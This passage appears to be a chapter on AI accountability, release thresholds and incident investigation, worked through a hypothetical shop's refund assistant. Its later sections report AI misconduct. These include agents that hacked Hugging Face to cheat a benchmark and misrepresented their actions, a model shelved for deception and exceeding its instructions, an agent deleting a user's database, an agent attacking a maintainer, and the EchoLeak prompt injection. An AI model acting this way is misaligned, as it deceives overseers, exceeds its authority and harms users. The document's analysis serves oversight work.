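Cooper and colleagues believe that better standards of care and audits at every stage of development can weaken these barriers. Their best example is unfair discrimination. Computer scientists could have dismissed it as the inevitable result of biased data, but many developed training methods to counter it, so developers who make no such effort now have a weaker excuse.

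### Moral crumple zones

When responsibility is unclear, the nearest person may take all the blame. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares that person, an operator who had little control over the technology, to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Blaming the operator protects the technology's reputation rather than a person.

One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off pumps that were supplying cooling water, and headlines blamed human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the steam generator, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, and they were misled because that tank stayed full. A clogged pipe that helped start the accident had been causing trouble for weeks, but managers had kept the reactor running.

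In 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona with a safety driver at the wheel. The local police chief soon said that Uber was probably not at fault and did not rule out charges against the driver. Investigators later found that the software had misidentified the pedestrian and that Uber's system disabled the car's built-in automatic braking. The driver may have been watching a television programme, so she may share the blame. However, people are bad at monitoring a machine for long periods and then taking over in an emergency, so it is doubtful that Uber should have relied on a safety driver in this way.

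Blame does not always fall on the operator. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses, and lawsuits and press reports blamed the machine or its manufacturer. The technicians could not see the malfunction, and investigators had spent months on the case before it became public. Elish concludes that moral crumple zones tend to form soon after a highly publicised accident, which is another reason to assign duties in advance.

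Elish's cases illustrate the pattern but cannot show how common it is. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with about 1,800 participants. Participants considered a two-member bank team that had made a mistake, such as discriminating against loan applicants, with no sign of which member was at fault. They rated the human's responsibility on a 100-point scale. The average rating was 7 to 14 points higher when the other member was an AI system than when it was a person. This happened even when participants imagined themselves as the human.

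These mistakes were imagined, and the researchers had not registered their plans in advance. Earlier studies also found that people readily blame an AI system when they judge it separately from the human. Shifting some blame towards humans is reasonable, because software can't bear moral responsibility. But the people who chose the system, configured it and decided what it could do could also be responsible, along with the human who worked beside it.

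Restricting an overseer's choices may not draw attention to the people who built the system. In an experiment reported in *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), an AI system limited overseers to six, four, two or one possible interventions. The number of options made no difference to how responsible the overseers judged the system's developer to be.

### Human review without time or authority

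The shop's two reviewers could easily become a moral crumple zone. Suppose 200,000 conversations a year end in a refund, and the shop wants a person to approve each one. One employee working 1,600 hours a year on this would have about 29 seconds per refund. If a proper check takes four minutes, the shop needs more than eight full-time reviewers, which might cost as much as the assistant saves.

*Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), which draws on policing, argues that this conflict is built into human review of general-purpose AI. Meaningful oversight takes the time and expertise that automation was supposed to free, so the paper calls promising both "incoherent". That claim is too strong for refunds, because the shop can review only the larger ones. If 5% of refunds are above $200, checking them takes about 670 hours a year, less than half of one person's time.

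*The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses the term "fictional human oversight" for arrangements that appear to keep humans in control but give reviewers no real power. It recommends testing whether reviewers have the expertise, time, evidence, authority and protection to make an independent judgement. For example, a reviewer has little authority if her manager complains whenever she refuses a refund, even if her job description allows her to refuse them.

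Even a capable reviewer may start to approve everything, especially when the assistant writes fluent explanations. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) suggests having reviewers record their own judgement before they see the system's recommendation, and give reasons whether they agree or disagree. Someone else should audit a sample of the agreements. The shop could also plant some wrong decisions among the cases and count how many the reviewers catch. If they miss most of them, the head of customer service should answer for the review process before anyone blames the reviewers.

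Poor review can be worse than none if it leads a company to use a system it would otherwise reject. *Humanwashing* (2026) quotes a warning that oversight policies can let agencies adopt flawed algorithms and avoid accountability for the harm. The EU's AI Act addresses part of this problem. *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) explains that the Act requires deployers of high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the competence and authority to exercise it. A refund assistant would probably not count as high-risk, so the shop would have to adopt this rule voluntarily.

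### Unfair contracts and duties without owners

Contracts can also assign a duty to someone who is badly placed to perform it. Farrag and Saber (2026), in *Where Accountability Lives*, compared the documentation for four AI coding tools with 18 policy documents from seven companies. The terms of one tool, Cursor, make users responsible for evaluating its suggestions. Yet according to its documentation, Cursor can evaluate a code change itself and record an approval if the risk is below a chosen threshold. Farrag and Saber found no documented way to record whether the user had evaluated the suggestions.

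Their study covers what companies published, not what programmers do. Other readers also disproved five of its eight original claims that something was missing from the documents, so the remaining three warrant caution. But an earlier study of nine coding tools, which Farrag and Saber summarise, found the same general pattern, in which companies gave users rights to the output along with responsibility for its correctness.

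Such terms can be reasonable. The developer cannot check every use of a general-purpose model, and the shop knows its own refund policy better than the developer does. The terms become unfair when the weaker party must accept a risk that only the stronger one can reduce. *Regulating AI Agents* warns that separating responsibility from practical control can make risk management worse. A small shop may be unable to change a large developer's terms, but it can give the assistant less access, find another supplier or cancel the launch. If the developer refuses to announce model changes, the shop should take that duty out of the developer's row and assign one of its own employees to check for changes, even though she will be less able to detect them.

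Some duties have no owner, and Iyer identifies three that teams are likely to miss: watching for changes in the tools that an agent uses, following its whole chain of actions, and checking what happens when one team relies on another's output. Australia's Robodebt scheme shows the danger of neglecting the third. An automated system treated estimates of people's average income as their actual income, and the government raised about $1.76 billion in unlawful debts. The estimates came from simple arithmetic rather than AI, but a similar mistake could occur if the refund assistant marked a claim as "probably valid" and the payments team read this as an approval.

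Iyer recommends assigning each of these duties to an owner who has the authority to act when a specified event occurs. For the shop, that event might be a new model version or a second refund on the same order. Ordinary error alarms would miss both because the software would appear to be working normally. Iyer derived these gaps from a model of how teams divide their work and matched them to public incidents, so the paper cannot be used to estimate how often real teams have them.

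### Whether some gaps are built in

The responsibility table assumes that the shop can find a suitable owner for every duty. Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026), in *No One to Blame*, argue that some combinations of people, systems and institutions make accountability unachievable "regardless of effort". They call this constitutive unaccountability, which occurs when nobody in the arrangement can explain what happened, submit to judgement and face consequences.

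The researchers narrowed 472 search results to 14 papers, followed their citations and eventually analysed 15. They then re-examined 27 interviews with AI professionals from an earlier project: 13 with technical backgrounds, seven with legal ones and seven who worked on the social side of technology. They identified 20 themes and grouped them into nine categories:

- responsibility spread across many people and organisations
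- actors that nobody can punish
- unclear or unfamiliar rules
- systems that people cannot understand or trace
- actors without moral capacities
- oversight that cannot keep up with AI
- blame shifted to others
- claims that AI is inevitable or ungovernable
- pressure to put profit first

Some of these conditions reinforce each other. For example, commercial secrecy makes a system harder to understand, which makes it harder to oversee. The interviews also showed that many people who build AI are unaware of the professional standards meant to guide them, so new standards will not help unless developers read them. None of the 15 papers discussed this problem.

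Nguyen and colleagues tested their ideas on OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent. One OpenClaw agent published a personal attack on a maintainer of a programming library after he rejected the agent's code. The agent used a humanlike identity, and for over a week nobody could identify the person running it. The researchers detected 17 of the conditions using a list of 20 questions, one for each theme.

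That count overstates how much is specific to OpenClaw. Three of the questions are whether the AI system is a legal person, whether it has the characteristics of a natural person, and whether it can understand or learn from consequences. The refund assistant would fail all three even if every duty in the shop's table had an excellent owner. The researchers also chose an unusually autonomous system, and their search for papers containing forms of the word "unaccountable" may have favoured pessimistic ones.

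Nguyen and colleagues disagree with Cooper and colleagues less than it first appears. Cooper and colleagues trace the barriers to accountability to the way people produce and use software, which people can change. Nguyen and colleagues accept that a company can fix unclear internal roles with existing measures, and that new rules could in principle counter the pressure to put profit first. Their strongest claim is about AI systems themselves, which cannot experience punishment or remorse. No audit will change that, but this inability prevents accountability only if people try to hold the system accountable instead of a person. Nguyen and colleagues propose either making humans liable regardless of fault or restricting where such systems operate.

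"Regardless of effort" is therefore true only while the arrangement stays the same. A rule requiring operators to register their agents might have identified the person behind the OpenClaw attack. The shop faces a smaller version of this problem if no one on duty at night can switch off the refund assistant. An audit would reveal that gap, but to close it the shop would have to give someone the authority to switch the assistant off or keep it offline at night.

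## Turning test results into conditions for release

Ten thousand conversations without a leak give the shop an upper bound of 300 leaks per million. To decide whether to launch the hypothetical refund assistant, the shop also needs a rule that links each possible result to a decision. As with the severity grades, the shop has to set this rule before the test.

### From a measurement to a rule

A good release rule starts with a metric closely tied to the harm. For privacy, that means a count of leaks rather than a composite safety score.

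The shop then sets a threshold based on how much harm it can tolerate. Suppose an average leak costs it $2,000 in compensation, staff time and lost business, and it is willing to lose $20,000 a year. That allows ten leaks in a million conversations. Money is a crude measure, because a customer hiding from a violent former partner could suffer far more than $2,000 worth of harm, and she never agreed to the shop's budget. But employees leak addresses too. If they leaked 20 per million conversations, rejecting an assistant that leaked ten would leave customers worse off.

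Because test results are uncertain, the shop should compare each threshold with the unfavourable end of the estimate. Some invented results show how this works:

| Metric | Threshold | Test result | Unfavourable end (95%) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaks of another customer's details | At most 10 per million | 0 in 10,000 conversations | 300 per million | Fail |
| Wrong decisions on claims | At most 5% | 80 in 2,000 claims (4%) | 4.8% | Pass |
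| Claims decided correctly in all of five runs | At least 90% | 470 of 500 claims (94%) | 92% | Pass |

If the shop had tested only 200 claims and found eight wrong decisions, the estimated error rate would still be 4%, but the upper end of the uncertainty range would be about 7% and the assistant would fail. This gives whoever wants to launch a reason to test more claims. If the shop judged the assistant only by its estimated error rate, an assistant with a true error rate of 6% would pass a 200-claim test about a third of the time.

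Sooner or later, somebody will want to launch an assistant that narrowly failed its tests. The rule should name who may allow this, and it should not be the managing director, who decides on the launch and may already have promised a date. The board could grant exceptions in writing, with reasons, extra precautions and an expiry date, because an exception that never expires amounts to a new threshold.

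A passing test result should also expire. Pan and colleagues recommend keeping a "reliability case", a written argument that records the conditions of use, the metrics, the test evidence, and the events that would make the evidence out of date, such as a new model version or refund policy. If a system can modify itself, they would treat every change it keeps as a repair that needs new testing. Rabanser and colleagues also recommend repeating tests at regular intervals, because the world can change even if the agent doesn't.

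The shop needs a trigger for withdrawing the assistant that distinguishes chance leaks from a leak rate above the limit. The assistant handles about 19,000 conversations a week. If the true rate were exactly ten leaks per million, two leaks in the same week would happen by chance about once in 60 weeks. If the rate were 100 per million, it would happen in more than half of weeks. Two leaks in a week would therefore be a reasonable trigger for switching the assistant off while staff investigate. This would stop an assistant exactly at the limit nearly once a year, but a trigger that never raised a false alarm would be slow to catch an assistant that leaks too often.

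### Staged release, narrower permissions and refusal

The assistant in the table fails only on leaks. The shop could run another 290,000 test conversations, or it could launch in a way that limits the damage.

In a staged release, the shop gives the assistant a small share of conversations and expands only if they go well. If the shop accepts up to ten leaks in each stage, it can divide ten by the upper bound on the leak rate, 0.0003, which allows a first stage of about 33,000 conversations. If none leaks anything, the shop has 43,000 clean conversations in total. The bound falls to about 0.00007, and the next stage can include about 144,000 conversations. Another clean stage would allow about 626,000, and after that the shop could open the assistant to everyone.

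Unlike simulated conversations, each stage exposes real customers to the risk, but real customers also do things that no tester imagined. The bound still depends on the assumptions described earlier, so starting with loyal customers who write politely would not give a reliable one for other customers.

Narrower permissions reduce the harm from a failure or block one way it could happen. If the assistant can open only the order of the customer whose identity it has checked, it cannot look up a stranger's address. Pan and colleagues suggest specifying an agent's work as carefully as a junior employee's, while restricting its authority as if it were an untrusted account. Separate software that the agent cannot override should enforce the limits. This is less convenient for the shop, because the assistant must pass more cases to staff. Narrower permissions also do little to prevent bad advice.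 For example, New York City's chatbot could mislead a landlord without any access to the city's systems.

Refusing to launch makes sense when a failure would be severe and irreversible, and neither a small trial nor tighter permissions would bring the risk within the limit. But customers who would have got a quick refund must then keep waiting. The shop should decide in advance what evidence would justify launching, or it may reverse its refusal to meet the next sales target.

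### Raising the requirements with autonomy

Rabanser and colleagues recommend using reliability metrics to inform deployment decisions, as safety-critical industries do. For example, an organisation could require minimum consistency and safety scores before an agent moves from an isolated pilot to live use. A customer-service agent might need to meet minimums for consistency and predictability, while an agent that writes code might face stricter limits on destructive operations. Rabanser and colleagues leave these thresholds to each organisation, so someone still has to estimate how much harm is tolerable.

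Rabanser and colleagues also recommend stricter requirements for agents with more autonomy. When a programmer reviews a coding assistant's suggestions, an inconsistent one is merely annoying, which they think is why coding assistants became popular despite their imperfect reliability. When an agent's output takes effect without review, nobody can catch its mistakes first. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may therefore be useful if someone reviews its work but unacceptable if nobody does.

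The shop can turn this into numbers. If the assistant makes errors at rate f and reviewers catch a share c of them, the rate that reaches customers is

f × (1 − c).

Suppose the shop wants at most 1% of its large refunds to be wrong. If reviewers catch 80% of errors, the assistant may get up to 5% wrong. Without review, it could get at most 1% wrong. The shop has to measure c, the share of errors reviewers catch, for instance by planting errors, because if they catch only 20%, an assistant with a 5% error rate will still leave 4% of large refunds wrong.

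An agent's action counts as supervised only if a person reviews it before it happens. Replit's coding agent had a human user, but it deleted his database before he could object. It was fully autonomous for that action, and its makers should have held it to the stricter standard.

### Certification in aviation and industrial control

Some industries have used numerical safety targets for decades. The aviation limit mentioned earlier, one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, is a target of the US Federal Aviation Administration, according to Rabanser and colleagues. In industrial control, engineers assign a safety integrity level, or SIL, to equipment such as the system that shuts down a chemical plant in an emergency. Rabanser and colleagues give the requirement for SIL 4, the highest level, as a dangerous failure probability below 10⁻⁵. (The international standard's range for equipment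 that acts only on demand is 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴, so their figure is stricter than the standard.)

The shop's threshold of ten leaks per million is also 10⁻⁵, but the refund assistant is used far more often than the shutdown system. At that failure rate, a shutdown system that faces one emergency a year would fail about once in 100,000 years, while the refund assistant would fail ten times a year. A threshold borrowed from another industry means little unless we also know how many chances there are to fail and how much harm each failure does.

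Butler and Finelli showed that nobody can confirm the aviation target by testing alone. Certifiers also rely on their understanding of the design. According to Rabanser and colleagues, the aviation regulator requires flight-critical software to run deterministically and sensors to be tested in extreme temperatures and turbulence, while the US nuclear regulator models thousands of ways a reactor could fail.

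This approach works poorly for general-purpose models, which have no complete list of tasks and no agreed definition of failure. Engineers can analyse a valve or a short control program, but they cannot yet read a model's weights well enough to rule out a dangerous behaviour.

Backup systems also help less when they use the same model as the system they check. If two independent checks each miss 1% of leaks, both will miss only one leak in 10,000. But Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents built on the same model tended to fail together, so multiplying their miss rates underestimates how often both will miss a leak. A second copy of the shop's model may miss the same leaks that the first one caused.

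Certification also depends on institutions. In *A Five-Layer Framework for AI Governance*, Agarwal and Nene (2025) describe five layers: laws, technical standards, assessment procedures, measuring tools and certification. They note that the EU's AI Act may require a fairness assessment without specifying the method or benchmark. Two auditors could then reach different verdicts on the same system. India has more of these layers in place for fairness, with a national standard that covers assessment, rating and certification.

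The analogy works better for a narrow product such as the refund assistant, even though the shop cannot inspect the design of the general-purpose model inside it.

### OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra

Developers of general-purpose models sometimes decide against releasing them. OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but dropped it after researchers raised concerns during internal testing, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). The company had described the model as state of the art in areas including software engineering, cybersecurity and science.

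OpenAI shelved its newest model because it showed high levels of deception and would go beyond its instructions without checking back, according to Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). Kanchwala, in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, reports that the model did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one of staying within its authorised scope and one of reporting the actions it had taken.

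These accounts suggest that the previous model was at least part of the standard for release. Comparing a new model with its predecessor is convenient because nobody has to estimate a tolerable level of harm. But a model that was no worse than a deceptive predecessor would pass. Chance can also make a new model look worse. If a company runs 20 independent evaluations on two equally good models, and each evaluation has a 5% chance of wrongly showing a decline, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. Someone still has to judge whether a decline is real and serious.

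The decision is good evidence that a leading company will sometimes give up a planned launch because of how a model behaves. It is weaker evidence that a fixed rule binds the company, since OpenAI set the standard, ran the tests and judged the results.

Withholding a model also does not control what it does inside the company. One unreleased OpenAI model accessed external systems during internal testing, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because it arose much earlier in development. Developers therefore need similar conditions for earlier steps, such as giving a model internet access or letting employees use it.

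### Outside assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI

Outside assessors can check whether a company applies its own conditions honestly, if the company lets them see enough. *An update on independent evaluators*, published by Anthropic in October 2026, announced that six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had access similar to an employee's. Anthropic compared the METR staff to examiners who work inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

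OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed in November, with pilots involving METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a six-person team that will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert the methods used to align or control them. The team may publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work.

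Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms of a six-week review. Transluce staff will study OpenAI's alignment evaluations using a handful of models, records of earlier tests and the models' raw chains of thought (the reasoning they write before answering). Transluce takes no payment, although OpenAI provides computing power and equipment. OpenAI approves the individual assessors and decides whether to grant their requests for further access.

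Transluce controls the content of its report, but OpenAI may see it in advance and request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce can say publicly if these restrictions significantly affected its conclusions, and it will disclose which access requests OpenAI refused. According to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI's principles for outside assessors also ask for time to fix problems before publication. A short delay can protect users when a report describes a weakness attackers could exploit, but an open-ended delay would let a company publish its own version first.

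A more serious restriction is that Transluce may not publish results about models OpenAI uses only internally. Under these terms, the public could not have read the assessors' results on GPT-6.1 Astra, because OpenAI never released the model. The unredacted findings go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. This gives the assessors someone other than management to respond to their concerns, but the committee is still part of OpenAI's governance.

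Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the pilots fall short of chief executive Sam Altman's pledge of employee-level access in September. AI safety researchers make the same complaint in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's, and plans a broader assessment in early 2027.

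### Objections to release thresholds

A threshold gives people a reason to aim for the score itself, and Rabanser and colleagues warn that this could create a false sense of security. The simplest way to game a threshold is to keep submitting versions until one passes. Suppose a shop accepts an assistant that gets at most 5% of 200 test claims wrong, and a supplier submits five versions, each with a true error rate of 6%. The chance that at least one passes is 88%. If the shop instead requires the upper end of the estimated range for the error rate to be at most 5%, the chance drops to about 3%.

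The shop can also make gaming harder by recording every attempt at the test, besides taking the earlier precautions against tuning and leaks. Without a threshold, managers can still exaggerate how good the assistant is, and nobody can point to a rule they broke. These points are a strong answer to concerns about gaming by people, but they do not solve the problem of models that behave better when they detect signs of a test.

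Critics can also object that companies set their own standards. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* addresses legal requirements including the EU's AI Act, but the company also has a separate Preparedness Framework. That second framework may define catastrophic risk differently, and OpenAI intends to keep revising it. A company under pressure from a competitor could weaken the standards in such a document.

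One argument for letting developers set their own release thresholds is that they know their models best, and a published threshold at least lets outsiders see when a company lowers it. OpenAI has also proposed working with other leading developers on shared standards, with or without government support. Shared standards would make companies less tempted to lower their thresholds to get ahead of a careful rival, but an industry that writes its own rules may choose ones its members already meet. Outside assessors help only if they can question the threshold as well as the company's score. This conflict of interest is a good reason to involve people who do not profit from the launch, but abandoning thresholds would give companies even more discretion.

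A passed test can also become an excuse for carelessness. After a leak, the managing director might say that the assistant met every requirement and nobody could have done more. Rabanser and colleagues anticipate this problem and insist that good reliability scores are necessary for deployment but not sufficient. Companies still need human oversight, isolated testing and monitoring.

The shop can build this into its rule by requiring the managing director to sign a statement, alongside the test results, of what the tests left out and why she is launching anyway. If the assistant later leaks addresses through a gift-receipt feature that nobody tested, she will have to defend her decision to launch despite the gaps, as well as the score. She would have an incentive to keep the list of gaps short, so the head of IT should draft it.

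## Recording and investigating a failure

Suppose the shop launches the refund assistant, and the untested gift-receipt feature causes a leak. Someone returning a gift asks where the refund will go, and the assistant replies with the buyer's name and home address. The buyer complains 40 days later. The head of IT has to find out what happened using only the records the shop kept.

### What to keep

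A copy of the conversation proves that the assistant leaked the address but not why. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, recommend keeping activity logs, documentation of the system and its changes, and information about the agent's tools. Sidhu and colleagues add organisational records, such as who approved a change and how staff should pass on a concern. For the gift leak, the shop would want:

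| Record | What it could reveal |
|---|---|
| Inputs, including data from other systems | Whether the model had received the buyer's address |
| Outputs, including any written reasoning | Whether the assistant mistook the recipient for the buyer |
| Tool calls and their results, with times | Whether it opened one order or searched for the buyer |
| Model version and settings | Whether the developer had just changed the model |
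| Instructions | Whether they mentioned gifts |
| Permissions | Whether the assistant needed access to the address at all |
| Human decisions | Who approved the gift-receipt feature, and whether anyone objected |

Ezell and colleagues recommend separate logs for each component, because the fault may lie outside the model. For example, the scaffolding might have cut off the part of the record that marked the order as a gift, so that the model never received that information.

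Full logs are a privacy risk, so the shop can't keep everything forever. Ezell and colleagues suggest storing complete logs for a default period, extending it for investigations that need more time, and keeping logs longer where agents handle money or sensitive accounts. In 2025, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years when it detected a violation of its policies. With a 30-day limit, the shop would have had no logs to study when the buyer complained on day 40. The shop also can't rely on the developer to have a copy, because some business customers have agreements under which the developer stores nothing.

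### Why a rerun may not reproduce the failure

The head of IT could resend the same messages to the assistant, but she might get a harmless answer. The model chooses words partly at random, the developer may have replaced it, and the order record will have changed once the shop paid the refund. Ezell and colleagues therefore ask companies to record the exact model version, the random seed (the number that starts the sequence of random choices) and other settings. Investigators of a severe incident may also need access to the old model in its original software environment.

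Even in a perfect reconstruction, the assistant may behave correctly most of the time. If it leaks the address in 2% of runs, there is a 13% chance that 100 reruns will show no leak. A rerun without a leak is therefore poor evidence that the buyer is mistaken.

Reruns are more useful for testing explanations. Suppose the assistant leaks the address in 20 of 1,000 reruns under the original conditions, and in 4 of 1,000 after the shop adds a warning about gifts to its instructions. The missing warning evidently made the leak more likely, but adding it does not prevent every leak. If the shop removes the buyer's address from the data the assistant receives, the assistant cannot leak it.

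### Three kinds of factor

Aviation investigators trace an accident through a chain of causes, from a company's habits to a pilot's last mistake. Ezell and colleagues adapt this approach to AI agents:

| Factor | What it covers | Possible example | Information needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| System | Training data and feedback, learning methods, standing instructions, scaffolding | The instructions never mention gifts | Instructions, change logs, scaffolding logs |
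| Contextual | The task, the tools and the information available | The order tool supplies the buyer's address to anyone with a gift receipt | User's messages, tool results, permissions and errors |
| Cognitive error | Observation, understanding, decision-making, carrying out an action | The assistant overlooks the label "gift" | Written reasoning, answers and actions, with times |

"Cognitive" here describes visible mistakes and does not imply a human-like mind. The assistant may have overlooked the gift label (observation), read it but assumed that the recipient was the buyer (understanding), or recognised the recipient and judged that the address would be helpful (decision-making). A clearer label might prevent the first mistake but would not prevent the last.

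Ezell and colleagues link cognitive errors to a model's reasoning, actions and log data, but not to the user's messages or outside information. An investigator needs those as well, because she cannot tell that the assistant overlooked a label, for example, unless she knows the label was there. She also has to read the model's written reasoning with caution, because it does not always match the process that produced the answer.

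EchoLeak, a weakness that security researchers found in Microsoft 365 Copilot in 2025, shows how little outsiders can learn without these records. A malicious email could cause the assistant to reveal confidential data. Microsoft fixed the weakness, and public notices described what had happened. Ezell and colleagues could identify likely factors of all three kinds, but they could not tell whether the model had mistaken the attacker's text for a user's request or had recognised it as malicious and complied anyway. They also had too little information to judge the fix.

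### Root causes and conditions that someone can change

A root cause is the underlying fault that led to a failure, and removing it should prevent a repeat. In an ordinary program, it may be a single line of code. A contributing condition is anything else that made the failure more likely or more harmful.

With AI systems, even the developer may be unable to identify a root cause. In April 2025, an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively flattering. OpenAI, quoted by Ezell and colleagues, said that several changes had each looked beneficial but might have caused the problem in combination. The shop is even less able to find the cause, because it cannot examine the model's training. But it can stop the order tool from supplying the buyer's address. That would prevent this leak whatever went wrong inside the model, and would still work after the developer replaced the model.

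As with Replit's repair, however, the underlying tendency remains. An assistant that confuses gift recipients with buyers might next reveal a phone number or a purchase history, so someone with access to the model should keep looking for the cause after the shop has blocked this particular disclosure. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants AI companies to log incidents systematically and study what "motives" drove the worst ones and how training and deployment produced those motives.

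### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents on a cybersecurity benchmark when they communicated without permission, reached the internet and broke into systems at OpenAI and Hugging Face. They did this mainly to try to cheat on the benchmark. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. On 19 July, a security alert at OpenAI led staff to the agents' activity, and the company announced its involvement on 21 July.

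OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) identifies several conditions that contributed to the incident. The benchmark had 898 tasks, including 198 that none of the company's models had solved before the incident. These 198 made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another. Some tasks were impossible, and agents rarely gave up on them.

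OpenAI also had monitors that read models' reasoning for signs of misconduct, but had not run them on these tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This estimate may be optimistic, because OpenAI had by then used hindsight to improve a monitor's ability to recognise this kind of behaviour. The tests also lacked the safeguards that OpenAI applies to its public products. In a later evaluation, running a model with ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software could lower its rate of compromising infrastructure more than a hundredfold.

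People also missed a warning. In late May, an OpenAI team saw some of the unauthorised communication and internet access. The leaders who handled a related security problem on 5 July did not know how significant that activity was. Staff repaired the affected service and resumed the tests, and the agents were communicating again by 8 July.

OpenAI could change all these conditions without fully explaining the model's behaviour. It now requires monitoring when sufficiently capable models use tools in training or tests. For the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

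OpenAI also looked for causes in training. It found that complex forms of cheating had become more common during a training run that contributed to the main model involved, and that training had reinforced them. It says only that this "may have contributed" to what happened. This hypothesis is reasonable, but there is more direct evidence for the missing monitors and unsolved tasks as causes.

### Two investigations of the same incident

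OpenAI invited two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems, to examine the agents' behaviour. They published their findings on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI, in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Their analysis was 91 pages long and OpenAI's technical report was 37, according to *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (Fortune, 2026).

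| | OpenAI | Outside reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Its own systems, staff and training records, with advice from firms including CrowdStrike | About 1,300 transcripts, more than 70,000 messages and files, and conversations with nine researchers |
| Time | More than five weeks after the alert of 19 July | Six days on the premises between 29 July and 16 August |
| Scope | Training, safeguards, the intrusions and the company's response, from May to July | Agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration, from 26 June to 13 July |
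| Left open | How its own procedures shaped detection and response | How the behaviour arose in training, and how well OpenAI's safeguards, investigation and repairs worked |

The outside review gave a second account of part of the incident. Wijk and colleagues did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and their scope did not include checking its claims. It also excluded the later intrusion into OpenAI's own infrastructure, which continued until 19 July, and the question of how training produced the behaviour, which METR considers central.

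The reviewers could not rerun the main model. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident and that its own researchers could not use it either. This is a sensible way to contain a dangerous model, but it prevents the kind of experiment that the shop could run on its gift conversation. The transcripts also had no times for individual actions, so the reviewers estimated them and checked their method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved.

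The reviewers obtained more complete evidence during their visits. OpenAI first gave them about 285 transcripts, chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out that the set was incomplete, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts from a broader search, including some from the first set. To check what was still missing, the reviewers drew 100 of the agents' messages at random and looked for the action that had produced each one. They concluded that they had a little over 90% of the relevant activity. With a sample of 100, that figure has a margin of error of about six percentage points. The shop could do a similar check by drawing 100 refunds at random from its bank records and looking for the matching conversations.

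In over 7% of the transcripts, agents had deliberately misrepresented some of their own actions. All the cases the reviewers found were small experiments and easy to spot. They found no agent that had succeeded in editing its transcript afterwards, but they could not rule it out. An organisation should therefore store its logs where the agent cannot change them.

Many transcripts were millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word), and the reviewers could not have covered so much material in six days without AI help. They relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, though the same model accounted for about 5% of the agents in the incident. It missed a large amount of data on one occasion, invented differences between two datasets on another, and often adopted the point of view of the agents it was studying. The reviewers checked what they could by hand but say they might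 not have noticed if it had lied.

OpenAI did not pay the reviewers, but it gave them about $400,000 in computing credits. It could redact any non-public information except the general terms of the review. The reviewers state that they note every redaction important to their conclusions. They also admit that some of their editing choices were affected by a worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in. They stand by their conclusions, but an investigator with a legal right to the evidence would have less reason to worry about this.

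Mowshowitz, in *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (2026), found OpenAI's report disappointing because it contained little reflection on the company's decisions and safety culture. The criticism is at least partly fair, because OpenAI acknowledges that staff should have responded earlier to some signals but was still reviewing why they had not. No outsider was responsible for answering that question publicly.

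### The US agencies' ten practices

After similar incidents at several companies, NIST, NSA and CISA, the US agencies responsible for technical standards, signals intelligence and cybersecurity, issued voluntary guidance called *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). According to Johnson's *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (2026), "super intelligence", or SI, is the US government's preferred term for AI. The guidance is mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, but deployers may use it too. The last column below applies it to the invented shop.

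| Stage | Practices | At the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Design and implement technical controls. 2. Build organisational and staff readiness | Limit access to orders, and rehearse a leak |
| Detect | 3. Monitor for unexpected activity. 4. Validate and secure the monitors | Search messages for addresses, and plant fake leaks to test the search |
| Respond | 5. Collect, retain and analyse evidence. 6. Mitigate and shut down undesired activity | Save the logs, and switch off gift returns |
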